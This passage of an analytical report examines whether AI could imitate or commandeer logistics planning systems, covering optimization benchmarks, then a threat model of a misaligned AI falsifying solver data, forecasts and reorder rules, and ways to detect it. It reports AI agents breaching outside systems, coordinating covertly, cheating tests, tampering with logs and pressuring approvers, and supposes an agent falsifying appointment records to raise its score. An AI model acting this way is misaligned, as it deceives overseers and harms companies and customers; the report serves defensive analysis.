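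Low rates of AI use in transport support their view of the pace, though the British rate has risen quickly. Their confidence in supervision is harder to assess. The students' occasional guidance didn't improve the language model's results in the inventory experiment. That was one small test, but a person overseeing thousands of orders would also give only occasional guidance.

Their commercial argument works best when a company bears the losses from its own mistakes. A distributor whose agent sends trucks to the wrong stores loses money that day, so it has a strong reason to fix the agent. The three distributors have no such reason to keep their planners, because most of the harm from a shared failure would fall on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make society more resilient to such failures. For food distribution, a government could require each large company to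 run its deliveries without planning software for one day a year, which would show whether its staff still knew how to do so.

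## Whether a general-purpose AI could imitate these systems

When planning software is unavailable, a dispatcher might ask a chatbot to plan the deliveries. The chatbot would have to formulate the problem from the dispatcher's description, with the right objective and every constraint, and then find a good plan. Recent language models are very good at solving such problems but less reliable at formulating them. Drivers would probably follow the chatbot's plan, but only because the dispatcher gave it to them. An AI that tried to replace a planning system without such help would also have to get drivers to follow its plan, and it would be no better placed to do so than any other outsider.

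### Stating the problem

In most tests of stating a problem, a model reads a description in ordinary language and turns it into a mathematical problem for a solver. The testers then compare the solver's answer with an answer key. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) lists the best published scores. The best score was 97.3 percent correct on NL4Opt, a set of 289 simple linear programs. It was 57 percent on IndustryOR, which has 100 problems from real industries, and 31.1 percent on RetailOpt-190, where several constraints restrict each plan at once.

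Many of the answers in the answer keys are wrong. Peran and colleagues cite error rates of 15 to 54 percent, the highest being for IndustryOR. They treat the published scores as optimistic upper bounds, but a faulty key can also lower a score, because a correct answer may be marked wrong. If 54 of IndustryOR's 100 answers were wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would score 46 percent. A system that scored 57 percent against that key must have matched at least 11 wrong answers. The 57 percent score therefore shows very little about how often models state industrial problems correctly. The 31.1 percent score on RetailOpt-190 is more trustworthy, because researchers checked that benchmark's answers by hand.

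### Programs that run but omit a constraint

On problems like those in RetailOpt-190, the solver found a plan for 91.1 percent of the programs that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, but only 0.5 percent of the programs were correct formulations of the problem. For Anthropic's Claude Opus, the solver found a plan for 72.1 percent of the programs, and 22.6 percent were correct formulations.

The gap is so large because omitting a constraint doesn't cause an error message. For example, if the truck can carry 10 tonnes and the consignments weigh 6, 5 and 5 tonnes and are worth €66, €50 and €45, a model that omits the weight limit will have the solver load all three and report €161 as the proven optimum. Peran and colleagues report that only 21 to 31 percent of failures are pure coding errors, the kind an error message can help a model fix. Asking a model to review its own work is also unreliable,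 because models sometimes change a statement that was already right.

An incomplete statement can still give the right answer. Suppose the 6-tonne consignment is ice cream, one of the others is bananas, and the two can't share a truck. They are too heavy to travel together on a 10-tonne truck anyway, so a program without the rule still finds the best legal load, worth €95. A tester who compares only the values will mark the program correct. If the company then sends an 11-tonne truck, the program will load the ice cream with the bananas. In one analysis that Peran and colleagues cite, a model matched the optimal value with only half of the required constraints.

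One way to catch omissions is to change a number in the data and see whether the answer changes. If the truck's capacity falls from 10 tonnes to 5, the best load should fall from €95 to €50. A program that still reports €161 has no weight limit. ReLoop, a system that automates this test, raised Claude Opus's score from 22.6 percent to the 31.1 percent given above. But the test only works for constraints that have a number in the data, so it can't reveal a rule that nobody mentioned, such as a store's refusal to take deliveries during school hours.

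Newer models probably do better. The tasks in *FrontierOR*, the benchmark drawn from research papers, give a model only a prose description and the data formats, so it has to work out the constraints itself. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, wrote programs that returned a legal plan for 69 percent of the large instances, according to a checker that the model couldn't see. Ten of the other eleven models did so for less than half. The 69 percent suggests progress, although a legal plan doesn't prove that the model accounted for every constraint, because a plan can satisfy an omitted constraint by luck.

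Models still omit constraints, however. In one FrontierOR task, a power company schedules generators that can increase their output only gradually. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max limited the increase between each period and the next but left out the limit for the first period, when every generator starts from zero. Its plan had a generator produce 166.88 units when the limit was 140. An inventory plan that ignored the first week's opening stock would contain the same mistake.

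These error rates matter less to a company than they would to an AI working alone. A company states its routing problem once and reuses the statement every day, so staff can compare a model's draft with old plans and add whatever is missing. An AI without such staff would have to learn the missing rules from failed deliveries or find a copy of the company's rules.

### Solving a fully stated problem

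Baek (2026), who also led the inventory experiment with students, tested only the solving step in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*. Each model received a complete mathematical problem with exact data. It could run Python code for up to an hour but had no commercial solver and no hints about methods. The ten classes of problem covered inventory, queues that share servers, and which products to offer customers. In one version, the model solved a single case. In the other, it saw only a general description and had to write a program that could solve any case of that class within about 30 seconds.

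In both versions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was on average within 0.1 percent of the best published method, or better, in all ten classes. The comparison was strict because Baek chose the best of several published methods separately for each case and included the exact optimum where a computer could find it.

The inventory results are the most relevant to logistics. In 20 cases, a store loses any sale it can't fill immediately, and the problem is too large for an exact solution. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote two programs for these cases, one for fixed delivery times and one for random ones, and they beat the best tuned published rule in all 20. The program for fixed delivery times took the model about ten minutes. By comparison, Gijsbrechts and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning method in 2022 with about 250 settings, each of which took roughly 24 processor-hours.

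The model's program is short enough to explain. A base-stock rule works from the stock position, although some of that stock will be gone by the time a new order arrives. The program instead estimates how much will be left just before that arrival. If $\hat{m}$ is the expected remainder, $\hat{s}$ its standard deviation, $T$ a target and $\bar{q}$ the largest permitted order, the program orders

$$q = \min\{\bar{q},\ \max(0,\ T - \hat{m} + k\hat{s})\}.$$

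It chooses $T$ and $k$ by simulation. With a target of 12 cases, $k = 0.5$, and an expected remainder of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, it orders 12 − 5 + 1 = 8. If the standard deviation is 4, it orders 9.

Researchers had already published this rule without the last term. Adding the term reduced costs by 0.45 percent on average, so much of the program's advantage probably came from a known idea that the earlier comparison had left out. Baek found the same pattern in queueing, where the model produced a slight variant of a rule from 2005. This hardly counts against the model's ability to imitate planning systems, because companies pay specialists mostly to pick a good published method and adapt it to the problem.

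The model did badly when the problem was too broad. Baek once asked for a single program to control every kind of queueing network up to a certain size. GPT-5.6 Sol returned a reasonable general rule, but its costs were 98 percent above the optimum on one simple network and 83 percent above it on another. With a separate request for each type of network, the model had come within 0.01 percent of the optimum on both, so somebody still had to know how to divide up the problem. In 3 cases out of 100, repeated requests produced a program that didn't work.

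Some of these benchmark problems may have been in the model's training data. Baek therefore ran the finished inventory programs on new demand levels, costs and delivery times, and they beat the best tuned rule every time. The ability is also recent. On six small inventory problems with known optima, the program written by GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, led to costs 30 to 79 percent above the optimum. The program written by GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, led to costs at most 0.14 percent above it.

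### Solving large problems from a description

GPT-5.6 Sol looks much weaker on FrontierOR, whose 180 tasks include routing, scheduling and warehouse location. A program succeeds on an instance if it returns a legal plan no more than 1 percent worse than Gurobi's, in no more time than Gurobi took. FrontierOR also rebuilds the specialized algorithms from the original papers to show how well human experts do by the same standard.

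| Who designed the program | Within 1% of Gurobi, any speed | Also as fast as Gurobi | Also as fast, 50 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 22% | 9% |
| Experts, from the original papers | 79% | 63% | 67% |

The experts' 63 percent is a better benchmark than 100 percent, though it may be too low because the researchers had to adapt some algorithms that originally used other languages or solvers. Fable 5 scored higher on the hard tasks than on the full set because Gurobi usually ran for its whole hour on the hard ones, which gave the model's programs more time to match it.

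A plan that matches Gurobi's may not be the best one, because after an hour Gurobi had often failed to prove that its own plan was optimal. The project's texts disagree about how often this happened. The FrontierOR paper gives 48.1 percent of large instances in one place and 52.3 percent in another, while *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) gives 46 percent. The figures may come from different versions or definitions, but neither paper explains the difference. Among the unproven instances in the 52.3 percent count, the median optimality gap was 24 percent, so much better plans may exist for some of them.

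Results improved when a model could test and revise the programs. For the 50 hard tasks, the researchers started from Fable 5's programs and let GPT-5.6 Sol propose changes over 20 trials per task. After each trial, the model received feedback on the plan's quality, the time taken and any broken constraints. The best of three revision systems, CORAL, raised the success rate from 51 to 78 percent on instances that it hadn't used for practice. Some of the researchers helped develop CORAL, but the other two systems both reached 76 percent.

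One of these tasks combines stock control with delivery routes, much like the grocery distributor's problem. Revising the program cut the average gap to Gurobi's plan from 34.3 to 7.0 percent, but the task still counted as a complete failure because no plan came within 1 percent. Other revisions made the results worse. A program for cutting material into pieces passed its practice instance, then ran past the one-hour limit on all four test instances. A company would want to see a revised program succeed on data from many past days before using it.

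### Why the two results differ

Size accounts for part of the difference. Baek's largest inventory system has one warehouse and ten stores, while the median FrontierOR problem has about 40,000 decisions and 18,000 constraints. At that size, the design of the program matters more. In a FrontierOR task about packing items into as few identical bins as possible, the programs written by GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both used 53 bins. GPT-5.3-Codex gave the solver a decision for every combination of item type and bin, and its program took 306 seconds. GPT-5.6 Sol used column generation, where each column represents one way to fill a bin, and its program took 7 seconds. Gurobi's reference run took 162 seconds.

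Specifying a problem more precisely helps less than one might expect. FrontierOR gave five strong models the mathematical statement as well as the prose for 50 tasks, and their average success rate went from 28.6 percent with the prose alone to 27.5 percent with both. Fable 5 improved from 34 to 44 percent, but GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 28 to 20 percent. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since these were single attempts. A model given a correct statement can also still make mistakes when it turns the constraints into code.

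Time to test drafts seems to matter more. Baek's models could test drafts for an hour before submitting, whereas a model making its single attempt in FrontierOR could repair its program only if it crashed. When Baek took away the ability to run code, GPT-5.6 Sol still wrote a good inventory program, but its program for one simple queueing network went from almost optimal to 9.7 percent above the optimum.

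The feedback in FrontierOR also helped specify the problem. When a solution broke a constraint, a checker that experts had verified identified the rule the model had missed. An AI that tried to copy a company's planning system from outside would have no such checker. The 78 percent is therefore evidence of what a model can do with a company's help, and the single-attempt results are probably closer to what it could do without that help.

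Wang and colleagues have announced a public contest that should give better evidence. Teams will build AI systems that design algorithms. In January 2027 the organizers will score the resulting programs or plans on 60 FrontierOR problems, and the finalists will face new problems in February. In the main track, each program will have two processor cores and between ten seconds and five minutes per instance. That limit is closer to the time a dispatcher can wait than the hour given to Gurobi.

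### Programming contests against people

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs heuristic contests in which programmers compete for the best score on a problem too large to solve exactly. Many of these problems involve routes, schedules or packing. In May 2025, an agent from the Japanese startup Sakana AI placed 21st among 1,000 people (Sakana AI, *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*). At the World Tour Finals that summer, an OpenAI model came second, ahead of ten human finalists (heise online, *AI loses in coding duel*, 2025). The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat it by about 9.5 percent after ten hours (Government Technology, *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?*, 2025).

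Sakana AI reports that its agent then won a four-hour contest against 804 people in December 2025, using about $1,300 of computing. The task was production planning, with machines that could make other machines. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) explains that the agent valued machines that weren't yet running as if they already were, an approach the organizers hadn't expected. One win doesn't show that the agent is consistently better than people, though, and its rating across all its contests would have placed it only 66th among active users.

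The 2026 World Tour Finals were far more one-sided. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) announced a match between the finalists and an OpenAI agent, with an extra prize of 600,000 yen for anyone who beat the agent and finished first. According to 안's *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, a report for the Korean broadcaster SBS, contestants placed mirrors, splitters and absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 given levels of brightness, with at most 200 changes to the layout. A person briefly led on the second day, but OpenAI's agent finished near the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best human score.

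Scores depend on how the organizers award points, so a score seven times as high doesn't mean a solution seven times as good. Dębiak's estimate is easier to interpret. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports his guess that people would have needed at least a few more days to catch up, and adds that the organizers had picked a problem meant to favor humans. OpenAI also won the separate Algorithm Division, but that contest asks for exact solutions to mathematical puzzles and is less like logistics. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the model in that division was comparable to GPT-5.6.

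These contests are strong evidence about how well an AI can solve a problem that has already been stated, because its opponents were among the best in the world and worked under the same time limit. They don't test whether it can state the problem itself, because AtCoder writes out every rule and calculates every score. Contestants can also submit a new attempt every five minutes, while a distributor that tested new routing programs on real trucks that often would soon lose its customers.

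### Borrowing a solver

An AI doesn't have to design an algorithm if a good one is free. The software that Wang and colleagues supply to contestants includes HiGHS and OR-Tools, and some of the best routing programs are also open source. A language-model agent that can run code can install one of these programs, enter the stops and truck capacities, and get a plan as good as any other user would get from it.

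Using a solver is usually better than having the language model work out the plan directly. According to Peran and colleagues, language models that improve a plan by proposing one version after another do poorly on problems with more than about 20 decisions, and simple heuristics beat them on round trips. Most of that research used older models, but a solver can still plan 10,000 routes without 10,000 calls to a language model, and it can provide an optimality gap.

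The ability to solve ordinary logistics problems gives an AI little advantage over people with a computer. Anyone could download a routing program before language models could write one. But language models do save time on unusual problems, where no ready-made program exists and a company might otherwise wait weeks for a specialist.

### Copying a function and holding a position

Suppose an outside AI has an exact copy of the distributor's reorder rule for yogurt. Given the same stock position, the copy calculates the same order as the original. But the supplier ships only what the original orders, so the copy alone has no effect on deliveries.

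The outsider also can't calculate today's order without today's stock position, which is in the distributor's database. Forecasts need the store's past sales, and routes need the day's orders. Baek's prompts supplied every number exactly, but Baek notes that real problems also require measurement, validation, deployment and judgment about objectives.

Prices are often private too. Suppose a carrier has agreed to take the distributor's loads for €900 each, while other customers pay €1,200 and rail costs €1,000. An AI that knows only the public prices will choose rail and appear to save €200 a load, but it will actually add €100 a load to the distributor's costs. If the AI learns of the €900 rate, it can make the right plan, but it still can't book a truck at that rate for itself, because the carrier offered it only to the distributor in return for regular business.

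A plan also needs credentials to take effect. The transportation management system accepts bookings only from certain accounts, and the warehouse releases pallets only against the company's own delivery documents. Drivers follow the distributor's system, so if it sends truck 3 to store 6 and the copy sends it to store 14, the driver goes to store 6. A better algorithm can save some trips, but its plan is still limited to the trucks the company has.

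Trust matters most when an instruction looks odd. A driver may accept a strange detour from a dispatcher who has usually been right, but will probably phone the office if it comes from an unknown sender. Companies come to trust software in a similar way, after it has produced good plans for months, and an outsider's copy doesn't have that track record.

The need for data and passwords is a weaker obstacle than the need for contracts, trucks and trust, because an AI that gains access to information can copy it as easily as it copied the rule. Contracts, trucks and trust depend on what other people own or are willing to do. For example, if an AI copied the carrier's contract, the carrier would still owe its trucks to the distributor.

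An AI with money could buy transport instead of imitating these systems. C.H. Robinson's agents answer an emailed request for a quote in about half a minute. Based on figures for the freight the company manages, a shipment costs roughly $620 on average, so a million dollars would pay for about 1,600 shipments, or about 23 minutes of its average volume. Those shipments could matter a great deal if the AI needed particular goods, such as parts for a laboratory. But it would also have to buy the goods, and it would gain no control over anyone else's food deliveries.

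A company could also give an AI a position in its logistics planning. A distributor might run a model's plans alongside its existing system for a month, find that they cost 3 percent less, and switch. Skill at stating and solving planning problems matters most here, because it gives companies a reason to hand over their data, accounts and trucks. But the trial would measure only the quality of the plans, and an AI with aims of its own could produce excellent plans for a month.

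An emergency could shorten the trial. If the planning software failed at a food distributor that had let its planners go, managers might accept routes from the first AI that could produce them. They would have to give it the day's orders and pass its routes to the drivers, and they might do both within an hour if food were spoiling in the warehouse.

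## Whether a misaligned AI could commandeer these systems

A misaligned AI that could use the distributor's planning system for its own ends wouldn't need its own copy. Suppliers would keep filling the orders and drivers would keep following the routes, because both would still come from the usual source. An AI has to meet five conditions to commandeer a planning system like this.

1. *Reach.* The AI can change something that determines the plan, such as the input data, the objective, the constraints or the finished plan.
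2. *Steerability.* The change moves the plan where the AI wants it to go, and doesn't just make it worse.
3. *Execution.* People or machines carry out the plan without approval from someone who has independent information.
4. *Persistence.* The change survives audits, stock counts and complaints for as long as the AI needs it to.
5. *Usefulness.* The resulting movement of goods helps with the AI's aim.

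An AI that fails any one of these doesn't control the goods, so a company only has to block one of them reliably.

How long a change has to last depends on the aim. Human thieves already divert single loads. Truck News' *AI demand — and tactics — drive surge in cargo theft* reports that losses from supply-chain crime in the United States and Canada rose 60 percent in a year to nearly $725 million, and that computing hardware was among the top targets. Some thieves pose as genuine carriers, and the drivers who haul the goods may not know they are taking part in a crime. The deception has to last only until the truck is empty. An AI that wanted to control a region's food supply would have to maintain its changes at many companies for months.

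### Steering and stopping

Breaking a planning system is much easier than steering it. The AI doesn't need to know what the plan would otherwise have been, and nobody has to carry out a plan of its choosing. But a stoppage is easy to notice. If the distributor's 40 trucks have no routes at five in the morning, the dispatcher will know within minutes and may send the drivers out on yesterday's routes. To steer the system, the AI has to produce a plan that looks ordinary. Even if it sends only one of the 40 trucks to the wrong place, the stores that truck should have supplied will probably phone before noon.

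A misaligned AI could still benefit from a stoppage. It could threaten to halt deliveries unless people met its demands, as ransomware gangs do, and a company that had laid off its human planners would find the threat harder to resist. But the threat would reveal that the AI was there, and it wouldn't let the AI choose where the goods went. Attempts to steer deliveries may often end in a stoppage anyway, because staff who find a strange plan can switch off the software until they understand the plan.

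### A false value in a proven plan

The truck in the solver example could carry 10 tonnes, and its best load was consignments B and C, worth €95. Suppose an AI changes the recorded value of consignment A from €66 to €100. The solver now works on this problem:

$$\max\; 100x_A + 50x_B + 45x_C \quad \text{subject to} \quad 6x_A + 5x_B + 5x_C \le 10,\quad x_A, x_B, x_C \in \{0,1\}.$$

In the data the solver receives, A is worth €100, while B and C together are still worth €95. The solver therefore sends A alone and reports an optimality gap of zero, which is correct for that data. But A really earns €66, so the load's true value falls from €95 to €66, a loss of about 31 percent.

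This plan passes a feasibility check because A weighs only 6 tonnes. Recomputing the load's value from the original data exposes the change, since the price in the customer's contract is €66. This works only if the company keeps its contracts where the AI can't alter them. The accounts also reveal the change, but more slowly, because the plan predicts €100 of revenue and the company receives €34 less than that each time it runs the trip.

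A dispatcher might see that something is wrong without calculating anything, for example when a truck leaves with 4 tonnes of spare capacity while two paying consignments wait on the dock.

Getting a particular plan by changing the solver's data is also harder than it may seem. Raising A's recorded value to €94 would have no effect, because the solver would still choose B and C. To predict what a change would do, an AI would need to know the other values or run the solver itself. In a large problem, changing one delivery can also send different trucks to several other stores, and somebody at any of them might ask questions. Even if the change put A on the truck, the constraints would still apply, so the solver couldn't send A to an address that isn't in the data.

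### A forecast that is ten lunches too high

The lunch store orders about 126 lunches a day, using a forecast with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If an AI raised the mean to 110 and left the spread alone, the order would become

$$110 + 1.28 \times 20 \approx 136.$$

The store would have about nine more unsold lunches on an average day. Its average daily cost from leftovers and lost sales would rise from €35 to €39.

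The store could soon detect the change from its sales data. A single day with demand of 100 would be weak evidence, because daily demand has a standard deviation of 20. But after 16 days, the average has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{16} = 5$, so a forecast of 110 would be about two standard errors too high. The store rarely sells out with 136 lunches on the shelf, so its sales records would include nearly all the demand.

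The effect is even smaller for goods that don't spoil. The base-stock example had mean demand of 20 cases a day, a lead time of three days and a target of 88 cases. Raising the forecast to 22 raises the target by 4 × 2 = 8 cases. The system orders eight extra cases once, then only replaces what customers buy. To keep adding stock, the AI would have to keep raising the forecast, and staff would see the stock grow.

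A forecast that is too low is harder to detect, because sales records understate demand whenever the store sells out.

None of this helps a misaligned AI much. A false forecast can waste a lot of money, but it changes only how much of a product goes to places that already get it. If a forecast added ten lunches a day at each of 4,000 stores, for example, 40,000 extra lunches would go out each day, all to stores that already sell lunch.

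### Fixed rules and learned policies

A misaligned AI could get a specific result more easily from a reorder rule than from a solver. If it raises the order-up-to level for yogurt from 100 cases to 150, the next order will be 50 cases larger, and the system may send it without approval. After that, the system places bigger orders less often, but the total still matches what customers buy. Each rule covers only one product in one place, so an AI would have to change thousands of numbers to shift a large volume of goods. A simple program could compare those numbers with last month's and list every change for a clerk to read.

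A single entry in a routing guide has more influence, because the carrier at the top gets the first offer of every load on that route. But a carrier moved to the top would have to send real trucks and collect real payments, and the carrier it replaced would soon ask why it was losing loads.

A learned ordering policy is harder to manipulate precisely and to inspect. Its behavior depends on many numbers set in training, and no single one of them stands for a particular product or store. An AI that retrained the policy with false costs would have to test it to find out what it now ordered. Staff couldn't find the change by reading the numbers either, but they could give the same stock levels to the current policy and an old copy. If the old copy orders 60 cases and the current policy orders 90, the policy has changed, even if nobody can tell which numbers are responsible. The company would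 have to store the old copy where the AI can't access it.

### When the agent is the misaligned AI

To commandeer any of these systems, a misaligned AI first needs access to it. A language-model agent already has accounts and passwords, accepts instructions in ordinary text, and can choose among several tools. It may also run on the model whose alignment is in doubt, in which case the company has already given the AI the access it needs.

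Stein (2026) writes in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent's model determines whether it tends to misbehave, and its tools determine whether that tendency can do harm. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for changing things, as opposed to reading or analyzing them, rose from 27 to 65 percent of use. Stein measured use by downloads, and about 90 percent of these were for software development, so the figures show a general trend rather than how many agents can redirect trucks.

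A freight broker can't easily tell whether its agents' model is misaligned. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in production from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The paper, which is about AI companies that let agents do their research, treats a misaligned agent with an employee's permissions as an insider threat. The comparison fits a broker's agents too, because a misaligned agent, like a dishonest dispatcher, would already have access to the dispatch system.

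Still, a thousand copies of one model don't automatically share a plan. One copy may see only one email and not know what the others are doing. But if the copies had the same tendency, their actions could add up without any communication between them. If agents that handled 5,500 orders a day improperly favored some destination in 2 percent of them, that would affect 110 orders a day. Copies can also communicate when nobody intended them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments took part in unsanctioned communication and coordinated over several days.

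That attack was one of many. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all acknowledged that their models entered outside computer systems without permission during research or tests, and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations about its agents' activity. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) names government websites and technology companies among the targets, but no logistics company. There seems to be no public report of an AI agent steering a company's freight or stock for its own ends. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies may discover incidents late. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that OpenAI discovered three of four incidents from June only in August or September.

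The agents in these cases mostly seem to have pursued assigned tasks or good scores rather than lasting power. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the July attack found a way to cheat on their test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

A logistics agent could misbehave in a similar way if its owner judged it by a score. Suppose trucks arrive late for 8 of 100 pickups. An agent with authority over appointments could change five of the missed appointments to the times the trucks actually arrived, raising the on-time rate from 92 to 97 percent. This would immediately further the agent's aim, which is the score. On the evidence from 2026, this seems more likely than an agent trying to control a region's food. It would also be easier to discover, since the customers would know that their trucks had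 come late.

An agent with a longer-term aim could be harder to catch, because it may itself handle several of the checks on its work. If a store doesn't receive a delivery and complains by email, the agent that redirected the truck may also read the complaint, answer it and write the daily report. The store therefore needs a way to reach a person directly.

Approval has the same weakness when the approver relies on the agent for information. Supply Chain Management Review's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026) describes a design in which a language-model agent maintains the settings of the forecasting and optimization programs, runs them and summarizes the results, while planners approve and carry out the plan. In the magazine's example, the agents predict a shortage at a manufacturer's eastern distribution center and recommend moving 1,000 units there from a central one.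 Managers get a short message with the reason, the cost and a confidence level.

That message saves the managers a lot of work if the agent is reliable, but if the agent is misaligned, they could approve a plan without learning that it had changed a setting. Their approval would be independent only if they looked up the stock at both centers and at least some of the recent sales themselves.

A second AI could review the first, but this adds little if both run on the same model. Even a separate reviewer may not help much. In one incident Financiarul describes, the model grading an agent's work didn't consistently flag the agent's unauthorized behavior. In another, the model running automatic checks tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation's results.

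It may also be hard to tell a misaligned agent from an unreliable one. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Liability In Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* claims that Walmart uses agents to reorder stock and reroute shipments, and that Flexport's agents autonomously manage about 40 percent of its freight forwarding. Its four examples of what could go wrong are hypothetical mistakes. In one, an agent pays for air freight because it mistakes a delay in the data for a delay in the shipment, and the original goods arrive on time. A misaligned agent could leave the same records on purpose, so the company couldn't tell from one needless flight which had happened. But an agent that was steering goods should repeatedly favor certain suppliers or destinations, while mistakes should be scattered across them. The agent could scatter its bad decisions to avoid notice, but it would then steer fewer goods.

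Companies have a financial reason to look for such patterns. Mondaq notes that standard contracts usually cap an AI vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid, so the customer bears most of a large loss.

### The systems compared

| System | Reach | Steerability | Execution without independent approval | Persistence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Through its data or objective | Strong, but hard to aim | Possible, though staff often review plans | Fails if staff recompute from original data | Limited to listed goods and places |
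| Rule engine | Through a few numbers or a list | Precise, for one product or route | Common | Lasts until someone reads the rule or counts stock | Small for each rule |
| Forecast | Through past sales or the model | Indirect | Depends on what uses the forecast | Sales soon contradict it, unless goods sell out | Very small |
| Learned policy | Through its inputs or retraining | Hard to aim | Possible if it places orders directly | Hard to find by reading, easier by comparison | Limited to order quantities |
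| Language-model agent | Often already has it | Broad, through text and tools | Depends on its permissions | May write the reports that staff check | Potentially large |

The entries describe each system as if it worked alone. An agent that can change a solver's data can use the solver to redirect many shipments at once, and can also explain the result to staff. Supply Chain Management Review's design connects an agent to a solver in this way, so the managers' approval matters more there than it would for an agent that only answers emails.

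### Obstacles, and how far they would hold

Freight moves through a great many companies. C.H. Robinson alone has 450,000 contract carriers, according to Computer Weekly. Shippers also have their own records and approval rules. Suppose ten distributors supply a region's food, and an AI has an 80 percent chance of steering each one unnoticed for a month. If the chances are independent, it has an 11 percent chance of steering all ten unnoticed. A discovery at one company would also prompt the others to look for the same problem.

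This protection weakens quickly as AI improves. If the AI had a 99 percent chance of succeeding at each distributor, it would have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at all ten. The chances also stop being independent if the distributors use the same broker or language model, even if they have separate trucks, warehouses and owners. Stein notes that an alignment failure in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. Using different models would help only if those models didn't share the same fault.

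Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do at each company. In March, project44 (2026) announced an agent for containers that are likely to miss their connecting ship. The agent contacts the carrier on its own and gathers a list of later sailings, but analysts keep full authority over rebooking. A misaligned agent with these permissions could still mislead the analyst by leaving out the best sailing. It couldn't rebook the container itself, and an analyst who checked the carrier's schedule would find the omission.

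Permissions have to limit the total effect as well as each action. If an agent may spend €2,000 on a load without approval, 100 loads a day add up to €200,000. Limits on the number of steps can also allow too large an effect. Stein cites a survey in which 68 percent of companies that deploy agents restrict them, typically to ten steps before a person intervenes, but an agent can look up a customer, calculate a price and send a quote in three steps.

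*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment (2026)* proposes scoring a supply-chain agent's autonomy throughout its working life. It applies the score to a simulation of the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise in which each stage of a supply chain orders from the next. A company could use regular scoring to detect when an agent's authority had grown, but a low score wouldn't prove that the agent was staying within its permissions.

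ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* makes a related distinction between what an agent may do and what it can do. An agent without a booking tool can't book through the normal route, however intelligent it is, but a more capable AI would be better at finding another route. Financiarul reports that in one of OpenAI's incidents, a model changed an organization's internal system and kept its access even after those changes were reversed. Permissions are therefore no more secure than the program that enforces them.

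Human planners can notice problems that permissions don't cover, such as a half-empty truck. In an experiment by Baek and colleagues, students who made the final ordering decision improved on the language model's results. But that model's mistakes were unintentional, and a misaligned model could write explanations designed to win approval. The Associated Press reports that in a test this summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malicious software. Planners who judge a plan mainly by the agent's explanation would offer less protection as models become more persuasive. Looking up a few figures independently makes a planner less reliant on spotting a misleading explanation.

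Planners also have limited time. Reviewing 5,500 orders at a minute each would take 92 hours, or a working day for about a dozen people. A random sample of 5 percent would take less than five hours. If an AI steered ten orders a day, the sample would have a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them on a given day, and a 92 percent chance over five days. If the AI diverted a single load instead, the sample would have only a 5 percent chance of including it. Sampling is much better at catching continued steering than a one-time diversion, provided that the reviewer can recognize a bad order, which becomes harder as an AI gets better at making orders look ordinary.

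Some companies want staff to see fewer problems. C.H. Robinson's Jordan Kass told Computer Weekly that the company's newest software will "heal itself when something breaks", without an alert or a person noticing first. This is convenient when a carrier cancels, but it would also remove some of the small surprises that lead people to investigate.

Physical counts depend least on how capable the AI is. If the record shows 300 cases and the shelf holds 240, no change to the software will put the other 60 on the shelf. Missing goods are also easier to notice than copied data, because a store that doesn't get its yogurt has an empty shelf the same day, while copying leaves the original data in place. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) describes an AI security tool that left its test environment and got into the systems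 of WorkOS, an American technology company, on October 25, 2026. WorkOS noticed five days later, when an employee saw unusually heavy use, and by then the tool had finished copying customer data.

A count is only useful if the person who makes it can report the result without going through the AI. Counts also need to be frequent, because a warehouse that counts once a month may not find a diversion until weeks after the goods have gone. And a count can't reveal a false value like the one in the truck example, where consignment A is on the truck, weighs 6 tonnes and reaches the right customer. Somebody has to look up the price in A's contract to find out that B and C should have gone instead.
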